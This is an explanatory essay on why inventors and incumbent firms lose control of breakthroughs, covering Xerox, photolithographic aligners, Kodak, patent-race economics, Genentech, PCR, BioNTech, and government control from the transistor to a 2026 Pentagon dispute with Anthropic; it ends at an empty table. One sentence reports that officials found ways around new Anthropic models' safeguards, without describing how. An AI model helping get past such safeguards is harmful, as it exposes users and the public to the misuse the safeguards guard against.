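Six hand-picked companies can't establish that the way they sold their products caused their success. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom warn against inferring from a company's success that its business model was good. Some spin-offs outside the six tried new approaches and still failed. A spin-off's governance may matter too. In *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, Chesbrough argues that a spin-off needs room to experiment and adapt, which can conflict with arrangements for coordinating it with its parent company.

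It is also unclear how much of this value Xerox could have earned. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom concede that the head of printing may have been right about Xerox's own prospects with an open standard. Xerox also kept some of the income from a technology it had let go, because it owned more than 30 percent of Documentum when that company went public.

### Missing a change in how the parts fit together

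Xerox also had trouble in copiers, the business it knew best. In the mid-1970s competitors began selling copiers that were much smaller and more reliable. These machines required little new science, and Xerox had invented the core technology, but it took almost eight years to introduce a competitive machine and lost half its market share in the meantime. Part of the reason was that Xerox charged for each copy, so its managers saw a slow machine as lost revenue.

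*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) offers an explanation based on engineering knowledge. It distinguishes knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they work together, which it calls architectural knowledge. A company that makes large ceiling fans, for example, might have separate groups of engineers for motors, blades and controls. Over the years, the groups learn what they need to tell each other and stop discussing anything else. The controls group may need to know how powerful the motor is but have no reason to ask what it is made of.

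Suppose customers want small portable fans. The motor, blades and controls work on the same principles as before, so the engineers assume they know how to build one. But in a small fan, the size of the motor affects the blades in new ways, and the blades' performance may depend on the weight of the housing. The engineers keep discussing the same questions as before and may not notice that they have overlooked these interactions until the fan performs badly. A switch to central air conditioning would be a much larger change, but the company would immediately notice that it needed people who understood compressors.

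The main evidence comes from makers of photolithographic aligners, which help produce computer chips by positioning a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shining light through the mask. Henderson and Clark collected data on every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. In early machines the mask touched the wafer, which could damage both. In 1973 Kasper Instruments, which had about half the market for these machines, introduced the first one that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer.

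The feature worked badly. When the mask touches the wafer, the two are automatically parallel, but across a gap the machine has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and angle. How well it does this depends on how the gap mechanism fits with the rest of the machine. Kasper had only slightly modified its old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, its engineers blamed errors in the way customers processed the wafers, because that had usually been the problem with the older machines. Canon then introduced an aligner with a much better gap mechanism. A Kasper team examined it and concluded that it was merely a copy of their own. Kasper's sales kept falling, and it left the industry in 1981.

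Similar changes in design upset the industry three more times. Perkin-Elmer made 78 percent of sales of one later type of aligner but only 10 percent of sales of the next type. GCA led sales of that next type with 55 percent but made only 12 percent of sales of the type after it, which Nikon dominated. In nearly every case the established company had invested heavily in the new generation, so unwillingness to spend doesn't explain the losses. Henderson and Clark don't claim that architectural knowledge explains everything. Kasper, for example, also had manufacturing problems and several changes of top management. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of what they wanted to study, so their findings can't show how common this kind of failure is.

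### Kodak's digital camera

Kodak is the usual example of a company that invented a breakthrough and ignored it. In 1975 Kodak engineer Steve Sasson completed the first portable digital camera, which the company patented but didn't sell. Kodak dominated amateur photography and earned most of its profit from film, and in the popular account its managers suppressed the digital camera to protect that business. The company went bankrupt in January 2012.

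Kodak had good reasons not to sell the 1975 camera. It was expensive, its pictures were poor, and managers doubted that people wanted to look at photographs on a television. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) points out that 80 percent of film cameras in use in the 1980s had cost less than $50, yet took pictures comparable to those of a digital camera with more than 2 million pixels. The electronic cameras of the time had fewer than 400,000. Even so, by 1978 Kodak was forecasting that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s, according to *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022), a draft that drew on interviews with 23 people from the company. Digital cameras did outsell film cameras from 2002.

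Kodak also invested in the new technology for decades. It introduced a digital camera for professional photographers in 1991 and built one for Apple in 1994. In 2004 and 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. But the digital business did not break even until 2003, and soon people were taking pictures with their phones.

The best reply to Kodak's critics is that no strategy could have saved the profits from film. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, makes this case in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016). Color film had as many as 24 layers of chemicals, which Kodak had to apply at precise thicknesses, in the dark, to a sheet moving at 300 feet per minute, so only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete. But a good engineer could assemble a digital camera from parts anyone could buy, and hundreds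 of companies entered the market. The new technology made assets such as Kodak's factories and skills in making film worthless.

Shih is defending a business he ran, but the weak profits of a market leader support his argument. That argument concerns film profits and leaves open whether Kodak could have done better in another industry. Fujifilm successfully applied its knowledge of chemistry and coatings to other products. Kodak tried something similar when it bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion in 1988, but it borrowed heavily to do so and sold the business in 1994. Kodak's choices probably made its decline worse, but it is much harder to argue that selling Sasson's camera in 1975 would have prevented it.

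### Why a newcomer may gain more

Even a company that understands a new technology perfectly may have less reason to develop it than a newcomer. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose a firm earns 10 from an old product and could earn 12 from a new one that replaces it. The new product would raise its profit by only 2, while a newcomer with no old product would gain the full 12. If development costs 5, only the newcomer would profit from developing it.

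*Competition and Innovation* explains that the economist Jean Tirole named this the replacement effect because a monopolist that innovates merely replaces itself. The difference has another reason when the innovation lowers the cost of making an existing product. A monopolist keeps its price high by selling less than competing firms would, so it saves money on fewer units.

The effect fits Kodak's position in 1975 fairly well, since every digital photograph might mean less film sold. Some people have explained Google's delay in releasing a chatbot the same way, because chatbots threatened its search advertising. The effect is a poor explanation for Xerox's failure in personal computers. Xerox closed its computer manufacturing business in 1975 and had little computer income to protect, so on Arrow's reasoning it should have been about as eager as a newcomer.

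### When the incumbent gains more

Arrow compared the profits of an established firm that innovates with those of one that carries on undisturbed. This comparison makes sense only if nobody else can introduce the new product. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) describes the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm earns if it invests in research and what it earns if it doesn't. The threat that a rival will introduce the product lowers the second amount.

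Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that this can reverse the result. Suppose a rival will introduce the new product unless the incumbent acts first, and competition would leave each firm with 4. If the incumbent acts first and keeps the rival out, it earns 12. It therefore gains 12 − 4 = 8, while the rival would gain only 4 by entering, so the incumbent would be willing to spend twice as much to win the patent. Even if the incumbent never sold the new product, patenting it would be worth 10 − 4 = 6, more than the rival could gain.

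If a monopolist earns *M* and each of two competitors would earn *D*, the incumbent gains *M* − *D* by keeping the rival out, and the rival gains *D* by getting in. The incumbent has more to gain whenever *M* is greater than 2*D*. This is usually the case when the products are similar, because competing firms undercut each other's prices. If the products appealed to different customers, so that *M* were 12 and *D* were 7, the incumbent would gain 5 and the rival 7.

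Most incumbents don't know whether a rival will appear. If the probability is *p*, an incumbent that waits can expect 10(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, and its gain from acting first is

12 − [10(1 − *p*) + 4*p*] = 2 + 6*p*.

The incumbent's gain from development is 2 if there is no threat of entry, as in Arrow, and 8 if the threat is certain, as in Gilbert and Newbery. Suppose development costs 3. The rival, which would earn 4, has good reason to enter if the incumbent waits. But an incumbent that puts the chance of entry below one in six will think it has good reason to wait. A company can therefore lose its market by calculating sensibly from a bad estimate of its rivals. Kasper's engineers made this kind of misjudgment when they dismissed Canon's aligner as a copy.

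Gilbert and Newbery's result also depends on whether the incumbent can keep rivals out by moving first. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes models in which past research gives a firm no advantage in making the next discovery. No firm can pull ahead, so an incumbent can't discourage its rivals by starting early. Kodak had a related problem once digital cameras became practical. Sony's public demonstration of an electronic camera in 1981 made the threat hard to ignore, and Kodak responded, but owning some of the important patents didn't stop hundreds of other companies from selling cameras.

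An incumbent can also gain control of a discovery by buying the patent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can sell patent rights, a newcomer that is better at research will always win the race and can then sell the patent to the incumbent. In the example, the two firms would earn 8 in total if they competed, while the incumbent would earn 12 if it had the market to itself. If they split the gain of 4 equally, the newcomer receives 6 for its patent, which is 2 more than it would have earned by competing, but the incumbent then decides what happens to the invention.

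The replacement effect is therefore strongest when an incumbent has large profits to protect and no rival seems close. It also matters when a new product would make the old one worthless whoever introduced it, because the incumbent has less reason to hurry while it still earns its old profit. Gilbert and Newbery's effect outweighs it when entry is likely, competition would destroy much of the profit, and a patent or a long lead can keep the rival out. Neither incentive helps a company whose engineers don't understand what makes the new product work. GCA had a strong incentive to defend its lead in aligners and spent heavily to do it, but its engineers still struggled to work out why Nikon's machine was better.

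## The view that inventors give up control by choice

An inventor who gives up a breakthrough may have received a good price for it. In Salant's example, the newcomer earns 6 by selling its patent to the incumbent and would earn only 4 by competing. Economists who take this view argue that many supposed losers made the best deal available. These are usually scientific first movers without a factory or a sales force, who trade control for money or for a partner who can reach customers. The argument doesn't cover licenses that a government forces an inventor to grant.

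Joshua Gans and Scott Stern gave the argument its best-known form in 2003. A start-up with a working invention can sell products based on it, or sell the invention itself to an established firm through a license, a partnership or a sale of the whole company. Gans and Stern call the second route the market for ideas. They expect start-ups to choose it when patents are strong and incumbents own assets that would be expensive to duplicate, and to compete when patents are weak and the assets are cheap.

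### What each side gains from a deal

*Negotiating for the Market* (Gans, 2014) reviews two reasons why both firms can gain. They don't have to pay for two factories and two sales networks, and they don't have to undercut each other's prices, though this second gain comes at the customers' expense.

Suppose an incumbent would earn 100 if it had the new product to itself. If the start-up entered the market too, each firm would earn 35, but the start-up would first have to spend 20 on production and sales. Competing would therefore leave the start-up with 15 and the incumbent with 35, or 50 in total. A deal that left the product to the incumbent would raise the total to 100. If the two firms split the gain of 50 equally, the start-up would get 15 + 25 = 40, compared with 15 from competing.

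Now suppose entering the market costs 30. The start-up would earn only 5 by competing, and a deal would give it 5 + 30 = 35. As long as entry is still profitable, a start-up facing an entry cost of *K* earns

35 − *K* by competing, and (100 − *K*) / 2 by making a deal.

When *K* rises by 10, the return from competing falls by 10 and the return from a deal falls by 5. Expensive assets therefore make a deal more attractive compared with competing, but they also lower the price the start-up can get.

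### The disclosure problem

Ideas are harder to sell than machines. Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't know what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free. A patent solves this problem only to the extent that it stops the buyer from using what he has seen. Arrow thought buyers might instead pay what similar information had been worth on average, which is too little for the best ideas. *Great Ideas (Don't) Sell Themselves*, Gius's thesis on auctions of digital start-ups, shows that fear of theft can leave only the worst ideas for sale.

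In the first example, the start-up could earn 40 from a deal or 15 by competing. Suppose the incumbent, once it has seen the invention, will copy it with probability *q* and leave the start-up with nothing. Negotiating is worth 40(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 15 only if *q* is below 62.5 percent. Above that, the start-up should keep the invention from the incumbent and bring out its own product. On this reasoning, a start-up may enter a market mainly because it has no safe way to sell its idea.

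James Anton and Dennis Yao showed in 1994 that an inventor without a patent can still bargain with a firm by threatening to reveal the idea to a second one. For example, if an incumbent that copied the product would earn 100 alone but only 35 against a rival, it would gain by paying up to 65 for the inventor's silence. The threat works only if some other firm could use the idea.

Inventors whose products are easy to copy get conflicting advice. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel (2008), in *Appropriating the Returns from Innovation*, recommend licensing when the inventor lacks the assets, copying is easy and there are many capable competitors, because the inventor will at least earn something. They conclude that EMI would probably have done best to license the CT scanner to General Electric. Gans and Stern's reasoning suggests that easy copying is a reason to stay away from the incumbent. The two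 positions are compatible if the secret is already out. GE was one of the first customers to buy an EMI scanner and could take it apart, so EMI had little left to hide. But GE would then have paid mostly to save time and avoid a patent lawsuit. A license might well have spared EMI its losses but, like a partnership with Siemens, would hardly have kept it in control of the scanner.

### What start-ups chose

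The route start-ups take varies greatly by industry. In hard disk drives, a new company pioneered each new size of drive, and the leader in one size never led in the next. In drugs, biotechnology companies made many of the discoveries, yet none of the ten largest independent pharmaceutical companies in 1997 had begun as a biotechnology company. Seven of the ten were already among the top fifteen in 1973.

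To find out why, Gans, Hsu and Stern surveyed small American research companies in 1999 for *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?* (2002). Their final sample had 118 projects in five fields, including biotechnology, software and industrial machinery. Some of the companies had venture capital, and the others had grants from a federal program for small businesses. They counted a project as cooperative if its revenue came from licensing or selling the technology, or if another firm had since bought the company. Just over a third of the projects qualified, including more than half of those in biotechnology but only about a fifth of those in industrial machinery.

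Fewer than 15 percent of projects were cooperative when the company had no patent and could easily get the assets it needed, compared with over 55 percent when it had a patent and the assets were hard to get. With the other factors held constant, the probability of cooperation was 23 percentage points higher when the company had a patent, 18 points higher when the assets were hard to get, and 17 points higher when it had venture capital. Venture capitalists know many established companies, so they may make it easier to find a partner. However, the venture capital result weakened when the analysis allowed for company size and other differences.

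The patent result is fairly convincing. If patents simply marked better inventions, we would expect the opposite result, because earlier research suggested that companies with better inventions are more likely to go it alone. The result for assets is less certain. Gans and colleagues asked managers how important it had been to control manufacturing, distribution, brands and service, and took a low rating to mean that these were out of reach. But a manager might have rated manufacturing low only because a partner handled it, so the deal could have caused the rating. The survey also left out companies that never got a product to market, some of which may have failed because nobody would offer them a deal.

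### Competing first and partnering later

A start-up may want a deal but be unable to get one yet because incumbents don't believe in its technology. Qualcomm wanted to license CDMA, a method for carrying many mobile phone calls on the same frequency at once. Skeptics thought it would never work, and a Stanford professor argued that it would violate the laws of physics. Qualcomm therefore made its own phones and base stations for several years. After proving that the technology worked, it sold those businesses to Kyocera and Ericsson and went back to licensing.

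*Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies* (Marx, Gans and Hsu, 2014) looked for this pattern in speech recognition, using about 15,000 pages of trade journals and a history of the industry. It followed 579 companies between 1952 and 2010. Sixty percent began by selling products or services to end users, and 38 percent by licensing their technology or supplying development tools. Buyers had trouble telling good technology from bad because by the early 1980s nearly every vendor claimed 99 percent accuracy.

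The study focuses on three technologies that were worse than existing ones at first but improved over time. These were speech recognition that ran purely in software, recognition that picked out a few key words and ignored the rest, and recognition that let users say anything instead of choosing from a list of phrases. Among the 118 companies that adopted one of these early, 12.7 percent began by competing and later cooperated, compared with 7.8 percent of the other 461. Among companies that had started by competing, those adopting such a technology were about four times as likely to switch to cooperating. Marx and colleagues found no similar link with switches from cooperating to competing, so general trial and error doesn't explain the pattern well.

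Vlingo, one of these companies, developed software for dictating text messages and searching the internet by voice. It first offered a smartphone app and later licensed the technology to phone manufacturers. Its co-founder Michael Phillips said the app made those deals much easier to get and was worth having even at a loss.

The percentages represent only about 15 early adopters and 36 other companies that switched, and Marx and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the technology caused the switch. Still, the study suggests that a start-up that leaves the market and licenses its technology to former competitors has not necessarily lost, because it may have entered mainly to get better licensing terms.

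### What a sale can cost later

The examples so far cover only the profit from one invention. Gans points out that companies also learn from making and selling products, and that this experience can help them come up with the next invention. A start-up that licenses its technology gets less of this experience, and the incumbent gets more. Apple, Google and Facebook all had chances to sell and decided to compete.

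This alone doesn't rule out a deal, because an incumbent that becomes more likely to make the next breakthrough can pay the start-up for that advantage. But a deal can fail if it makes an outsider more likely to make that breakthrough. In the first example, a deal raised the two firms' combined profit by 50. Suppose leadership in the next generation is worth 200, and the deal reduces the chance that one of them will get it from 80 to 50 percent. They would lose 60 on average to gain 50, so no price could make both better off.

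### Genentech, Eli Lilly and Roche

Genentech sold one of its first inventions and kept another. The biochemist Herbert Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded the company in April 1976 to make human proteins in genetically altered bacteria. A month later Swanson offered the City of Hope medical center in California about $300,000 over two years to build the genes. According to the appeal court's opinion in *City of Hope National Medical Center v. Genentech, Inc*, published by FindLaw, the contract gave Genentech ownership of any patents and City of Hope 2 percent of sales. City of Hope was therefore the first to trade control of this technology for income.

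In 1978 Genentech and City of Hope made human insulin in bacteria, ahead of teams at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco. Genentech had no income at the time, according to Stern's *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995). It licensed the insulin to Eli Lilly, which had received the University of Toronto's trial license in the 1920s and now dominated American sales of animal insulin. Lilly paid $500,000 up front and agreed to royalties of 6 percent for Genentech and 2 percent for City of Hope. It handled the clinical trials, production and sales, and American regulators approved the drug in 1982. Genentech's *Pioneering Partnerships* explains that Lilly could test and market the drug much faster than a small company could.

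City of Hope eventually received $133 million from Lilly's licensed sales. At a 2 percent royalty, that implies sales of over $6 billion. If the original rates applied throughout, Genentech's own share was about $400 million. In 1980 Swanson had offered City of Hope $400,000 to cut its royalty to 1 percent and delay it until 1985, but it refused.

Genentech gave up the decisions about insulin but not about its other products. Boggs explains in *Eli Lilly and Co. v. Genentech, Inc* that the license let Lilly use Genentech's bacteria only for a limited purpose. Genentech began selling human growth hormone itself in 1985 and earned $2.9 billion in sales. Only a few specialists prescribed the hormone, so a small sales force could reach them. Gans and Stern would predict this, since the same company with the same technology made a deal where the assets it lacked were expensive and competed where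 they were cheap.

The arrangement was expensive to enforce. When Lilly sold growth hormone without a license, Genentech sued. Lilly agreed to pay $145 million to end the eight-year patent battle, BioWorld reported. The settlement also ended a dispute over the 1978 insulin contract. City of Hope sued Genentech over unpaid royalties on other licenses and won $300 million. It also won $200 million in punitive damages, but California's Supreme Court later threw those out, according to Courthouse News. A party that keeps only a share of the income depends on its partner to report the sales, and for years City of Hope couldn't get a full list of Genentech's licenses.

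In 1990 Genentech gave up much more, when the Swiss drug company Roche paid $2.1 billion for 60 percent of it. Genentech was profitable, but sales of its heart attack drug had disappointed investors, and it wanted money for research. Only about $500 million went to the company, and the rest to shareholders. Genentech kept its own managers and research program, so for years the change in ownership had little effect on who made the scientific decisions.

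Roche bought out the other shareholders in 1999 and sold some of the shares back to the public that year. In 2009 it paid $46.8 billion for the 44 percent it did not own. Genentech's independent directors had turned down $89 a share and eventually got $95. The directors could bargain over the price, but no other company could buy control, because Genentech's shareholders had let Roche take it in 1990.

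### Cetus and PCR

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen piece of DNA millions of times, so labs can detect tiny amounts of a virus or identify a person from a trace of blood. Kary Mullis thought of it in 1983 while working at Cetus, a California biotechnology company, and his colleagues helped make it reliable. Cetus paid him a $10,000 bonus. The company developed PCR instruments with a partner, but it had staked its future on a cancer drug, interleukin-2.

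In 1990 American regulators declined to approve the drug without more data. The next year Cetus agreed to merge with another biotechnology company, Chiron, and sold PCR to Roche for $300 million. Cetus gave up all its decision rights, so Roche decided who could get a license and what it cost. Many laboratories complained about Roche's fees.

A common estimate puts Roche's royalties from the patents at about $2 billion. If Roche had received that sum in equal yearly amounts over the 14 years until the main American patents expired, it would have been worth about $1.05 billion in 1991, discounted at 10 percent a year, or more than three times what Cetus got. But Roche also took on risks and costs, including long lawsuits over the enzyme that PCR uses. Cetus did sell at a good moment, a few months after a jury upheld its patents against a challenge from DuPont. The price may have been fair given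 what anyone knew in 1991, but a company with more money could have waited.

### BioNTech and Pfizer

BioNTech, a German company, had never sold a vaccine when it started work on one for COVID-19 in January 2020. Its vaccine used messenger RNA, which gives cells instructions for making a protein, and relied partly on earlier discoveries at the University of Pennsylvania. BioNTech lost €179 million in 2019 and could not have run a worldwide trial and produced billions of doses on its own.

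BioNTech nevertheless got unusually favorable terms from Pfizer that spring. Pfizer paid $185 million upfront, $113 million of it for BioNTech shares, and promised up to $563 million more if the project reached certain goals. Pfizer also paid the development costs at first, and BioNTech was to repay half later. The companies split the gross profits equally. Pfizer ran the main trial and negotiated sales in most countries, while BioNTech kept sales in Germany and Turkey and held the marketing approvals in the United States and the European Union. In 2021 BioNTech earned a net profit of €10.3 billion.

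Moderna, an American company with similar technology, sold its vaccine itself, with a great deal of government money, and kept the decisions about price and supply. Its profit in 2021 was $12.2 billion, almost exactly the same as BioNTech's at that year's exchange rate. Moderna shipped about 800 million doses. Pfizer and BioNTech delivered roughly three times as many, so BioNTech's share of a much larger business was worth about as much as the whole of Moderna's. BioNTech gave up some control by working with Pfizer, but apparently little or no income.

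### How free the choice was

| Deal | What the seller's side received | Who made the main decisions afterward | The inventor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genentech and Lilly, insulin, 1978 | $500,000 and 6% of sales | Lilly, for insulin only | No income |
| Genentech and Roche, 1990 | $2.1 billion for 60% | Mostly Genentech's managers | Profitable, wanted research money |
| Genentech and Roche, 2009 | $46.8 billion for the remaining 44% | Roche | Profitable, but Roche already had a majority |
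| Cetus and Roche, PCR, 1991 | $300 million | Roche | Weakened by the failure to win drug approval |
| BioNTech and Pfizer, vaccine, 2020 | $185 million up front and half of gross profits | Shared, with Pfizer in charge of most sales | Losing money, but with over €500 million in cash |

Lack of money alone doesn't explain these terms. BioNTech was losing money too, but it had cash in reserve and a partner for China, and Pfizer had no comparable vaccine. The two companies had also worked together on influenza since 2018, which made it easier to share information. Genentech had far less to fall back on in 1978. But Lilly had reason to worry that someone else would use the new technology to compete with its insulin business, and Genentech could offer Lilly the product it needed.

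A voluntary sale, such as Cetus's, isn't enough to support the view, because a failing firm may also sell voluntarily when it has no better option. Marx and colleagues tried to separate good sales from desperate ones by checking whether investors got back more than they had put in. Where the price was unknown, they checked whether the company was growing or its leader had joined the buyer. About a quarter of the acquisitions in speech recognition failed this test. Gans and colleagues counted every acquisition as cooperation, so some of the deals in their survey may have been rescues.

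"The inventor" is also often several parties with different interests. Genentech's shareholders received most of Roche's money in 1990, while its scientists had to work under the new owner. Mullis, who invented PCR, had no say in its sale.

The terms of a license can affect control as much as the price does. Microsoft could supply the makers of IBM-compatible computers because its license to IBM was not exclusive. An exclusive license might have brought in more money at first but would have shut Microsoft out of that market. AI developers that depend on a larger company for money and data centers face a similar choice about exclusivity.

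## The view that governments decide who keeps control

A government can change who controls a technology even when the inventor has strong patents, its own factories and no wish to sell. On this view, states leave products such as running shoes and soft drinks to the market but step in when a technology matters to national security or the whole economy. Sales networks, management and licensing deals decide the outcome only as long as the government stays out. The standard cases are the transistor, nuclear fission and penicillin, from the 1930s to the 1950s.

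### The transistor

AT&T had all the assets that EMI had needed. It ran most of America's telephone service, and its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment. In December 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, built the first working transistor, a small solid device that amplifies and switches electric signals. AT&T was thus the scientific first mover, and its own telephone business was the largest potential customer.

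In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolizing telephone equipment and asked the court to separate them. While the case was pending, AT&T licensed the transistor widely. In April 1952 its engineers spent more than a week teaching about 40 companies, including Texas Instruments, how to make transistors, for a $25,000 advance on royalties. The company that became Sony took a license soon afterward.

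AT&T had other reasons to share. It usually got access to other companies' patents by exchanging licenses, and it expected outsiders to improve a device it wanted mainly for its own network. The early licenses could therefore count as a voluntary deal, although the lawsuit surely made AT&T more willing to share.

The 1956 settlement left AT&T much less choice. The Defense Department relied on Bell for weapons work and had argued against a breakup, so AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it had to license all its existing patents without royalties and stay out of nearly every business except telecommunications and government work. It could not sell transistors on the open market, so that market went to companies such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild.

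*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) examines how the decree affected later invention. To estimate what would have happened without the decree, it compares how often later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents from other owners. A 2017 version of the paper estimates that the decree increased later inventions building on Bell's patents by 17 percent. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

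The increase lasted, but it occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a newcomer with free use of Bell's patents had few customers for a better telephone switch. In AT&T's home market, then, the owner of the assets kept control even after the government opened the patents.

The 17 percent figure covers all of Bell's patents and is probably weak evidence about the transistor itself, which AT&T had been licensing for years before the decree. Citations also measure invention, not who set prices or decided what to build. The ban on entering other markets is clearer evidence about commercial control, because AT&T had the factories and the knowledge to become a major seller of transistors.

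### Nuclear fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If each neutron that hits an atom releases two more, the number of neutrons doubles at every step. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work. He feared that others would use the idea for weapons, so in 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret until 1949.

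Szilard had an idea but no working reaction, so he was not yet a scientific first mover. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team, which included Szilard, produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. By then the U.S. Army was taking over the work. Szilard had helped bring the government in by getting Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt in 1939.

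The U.S. government employed the physicists and also wanted their patents. Szilard had made some of his inventions before the government employed him, and in 1943 he gave up his claims for about $15,000. The patent office granted Fermi and Szilard a patent on the reactor in 1955, but the United States owned it.

Szilard also lost any say over how the government used the bomb. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. The petition went through Army channels, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombing. But Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer and two other physicists advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Some physicists therefore still had influence, but the government decided which ones to consult.

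In 1946 Congress gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissionable material and barred private patents on atomic weapons. Physicists helped defeat a rival bill that they thought would leave too much power with the military. From 1954 private companies could build and run reactors, but only with a government license.

Fission is the most complete case of state control, but it isn't evidence that the state overruled the market. The wartime project cost about $2 billion and had no commercial product, so no company would probably have built the bomb on its own.

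### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in London in 1928. Howard Florey's team at Oxford first made it work as a treatment, curing infected mice in 1940. The biochemist Ernst Chain wanted to patent the team's work, but leaders of British medical research considered this unethical. British factories were busy with the war, so Florey took the mold to the United States in 1941.

A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found a better way to feed the penicillin mold and grow it in deep tanks. The War Production Board then recruited about 20 companies, controlled their supplies and distributed the drug. The government also let the companies share results without fear of antitrust suits. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. British manufacturers later paid American companies for production know-how.

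The companies that could produce penicillin might well have gained commercial control of it without government direction. Pfizer already knew how to grow mold in tanks from making citric acid, and nobody in Britain had comparable capacity to spare. The government mainly sped up production and spread it over many companies, so no single firm controlled the drug after the war.

### How a government shifts control

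Compulsory licensing takes away an inventor's power to exclude others. In the earlier example of a product worth 100 and a single distributor, it would cut the inventor's share from 50 to 10. The government gains no control, and the inventor may keep its other businesses, as AT&T did.

A government can also pay for the technology and decide who may know about it. These methods work best when the state is the main customer, as it was for the atomic bomb. An inventor with many private customers can reject the government's terms, though doing so means losing the government's business.

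A government can require official approval for the sale or use of a product without taking ownership of it. A regulator that can block a product can also attach conditions to it without paying anything. The license requirement for private reactors works this way.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American AI company Anthropic tried to keep some control over how the U.S. military used its model, Claude. Its contracts barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without human control. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

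On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. That would have come close to compulsory licensing, except that the government itself would have been the user.

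Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. This extended the government's use of its purchasing power from the Pentagon's own contracts to those of its suppliers. Anthropic told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, while its own Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years.

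Reports about the outcome conflict because Hegseth used two laws and Anthropic had to challenge their use in different courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had no evidence that it would sabotage Claude. The government's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, and the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation. Lin struck down the designation under one law and the broader ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and she blocked enforcement of the president's order. The government's appeal of her earlier preliminary order was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

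On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted 2 to 1 to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The judges disagreed over whether a company can be a supply chain risk without bad intentions. The majority held that Anthropic's conduct matters, not its motives, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She read the majority's definition as covering any contractor willing and able to enforce usage limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, shares that worry.

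So the designation stands for the Pentagon's own purchasing, for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request. The practical result is similar to the one the news site MeriTalk described after the preliminary rulings in April. Contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but they may use it elsewhere, and other agencies can still buy it.

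The Pentagon has not gained control of Claude. It gave up a product that Hegseth had praised, while Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the customer. Those restrictions were weaker than they sound because they rested on a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used its model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, takes the Pentagon's side, arguing that the military cannot depend on a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

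### Export controls, American bills and the EU

In June 2026 the government acted against the same company much faster, by withholding permission to operate. About three days after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to them. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, and the order forced the systems to shut down, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review. For more than two weeks, Anthropic could not decide who got the two finished models it owned.

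Congress has not yet passed a law making such powers routine. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They regard the approval requirement in one, the MONITOR Act, as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. Similar powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect in the European Union on August 2, 2026, under the AI Act.

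| Measure | Distinctive power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
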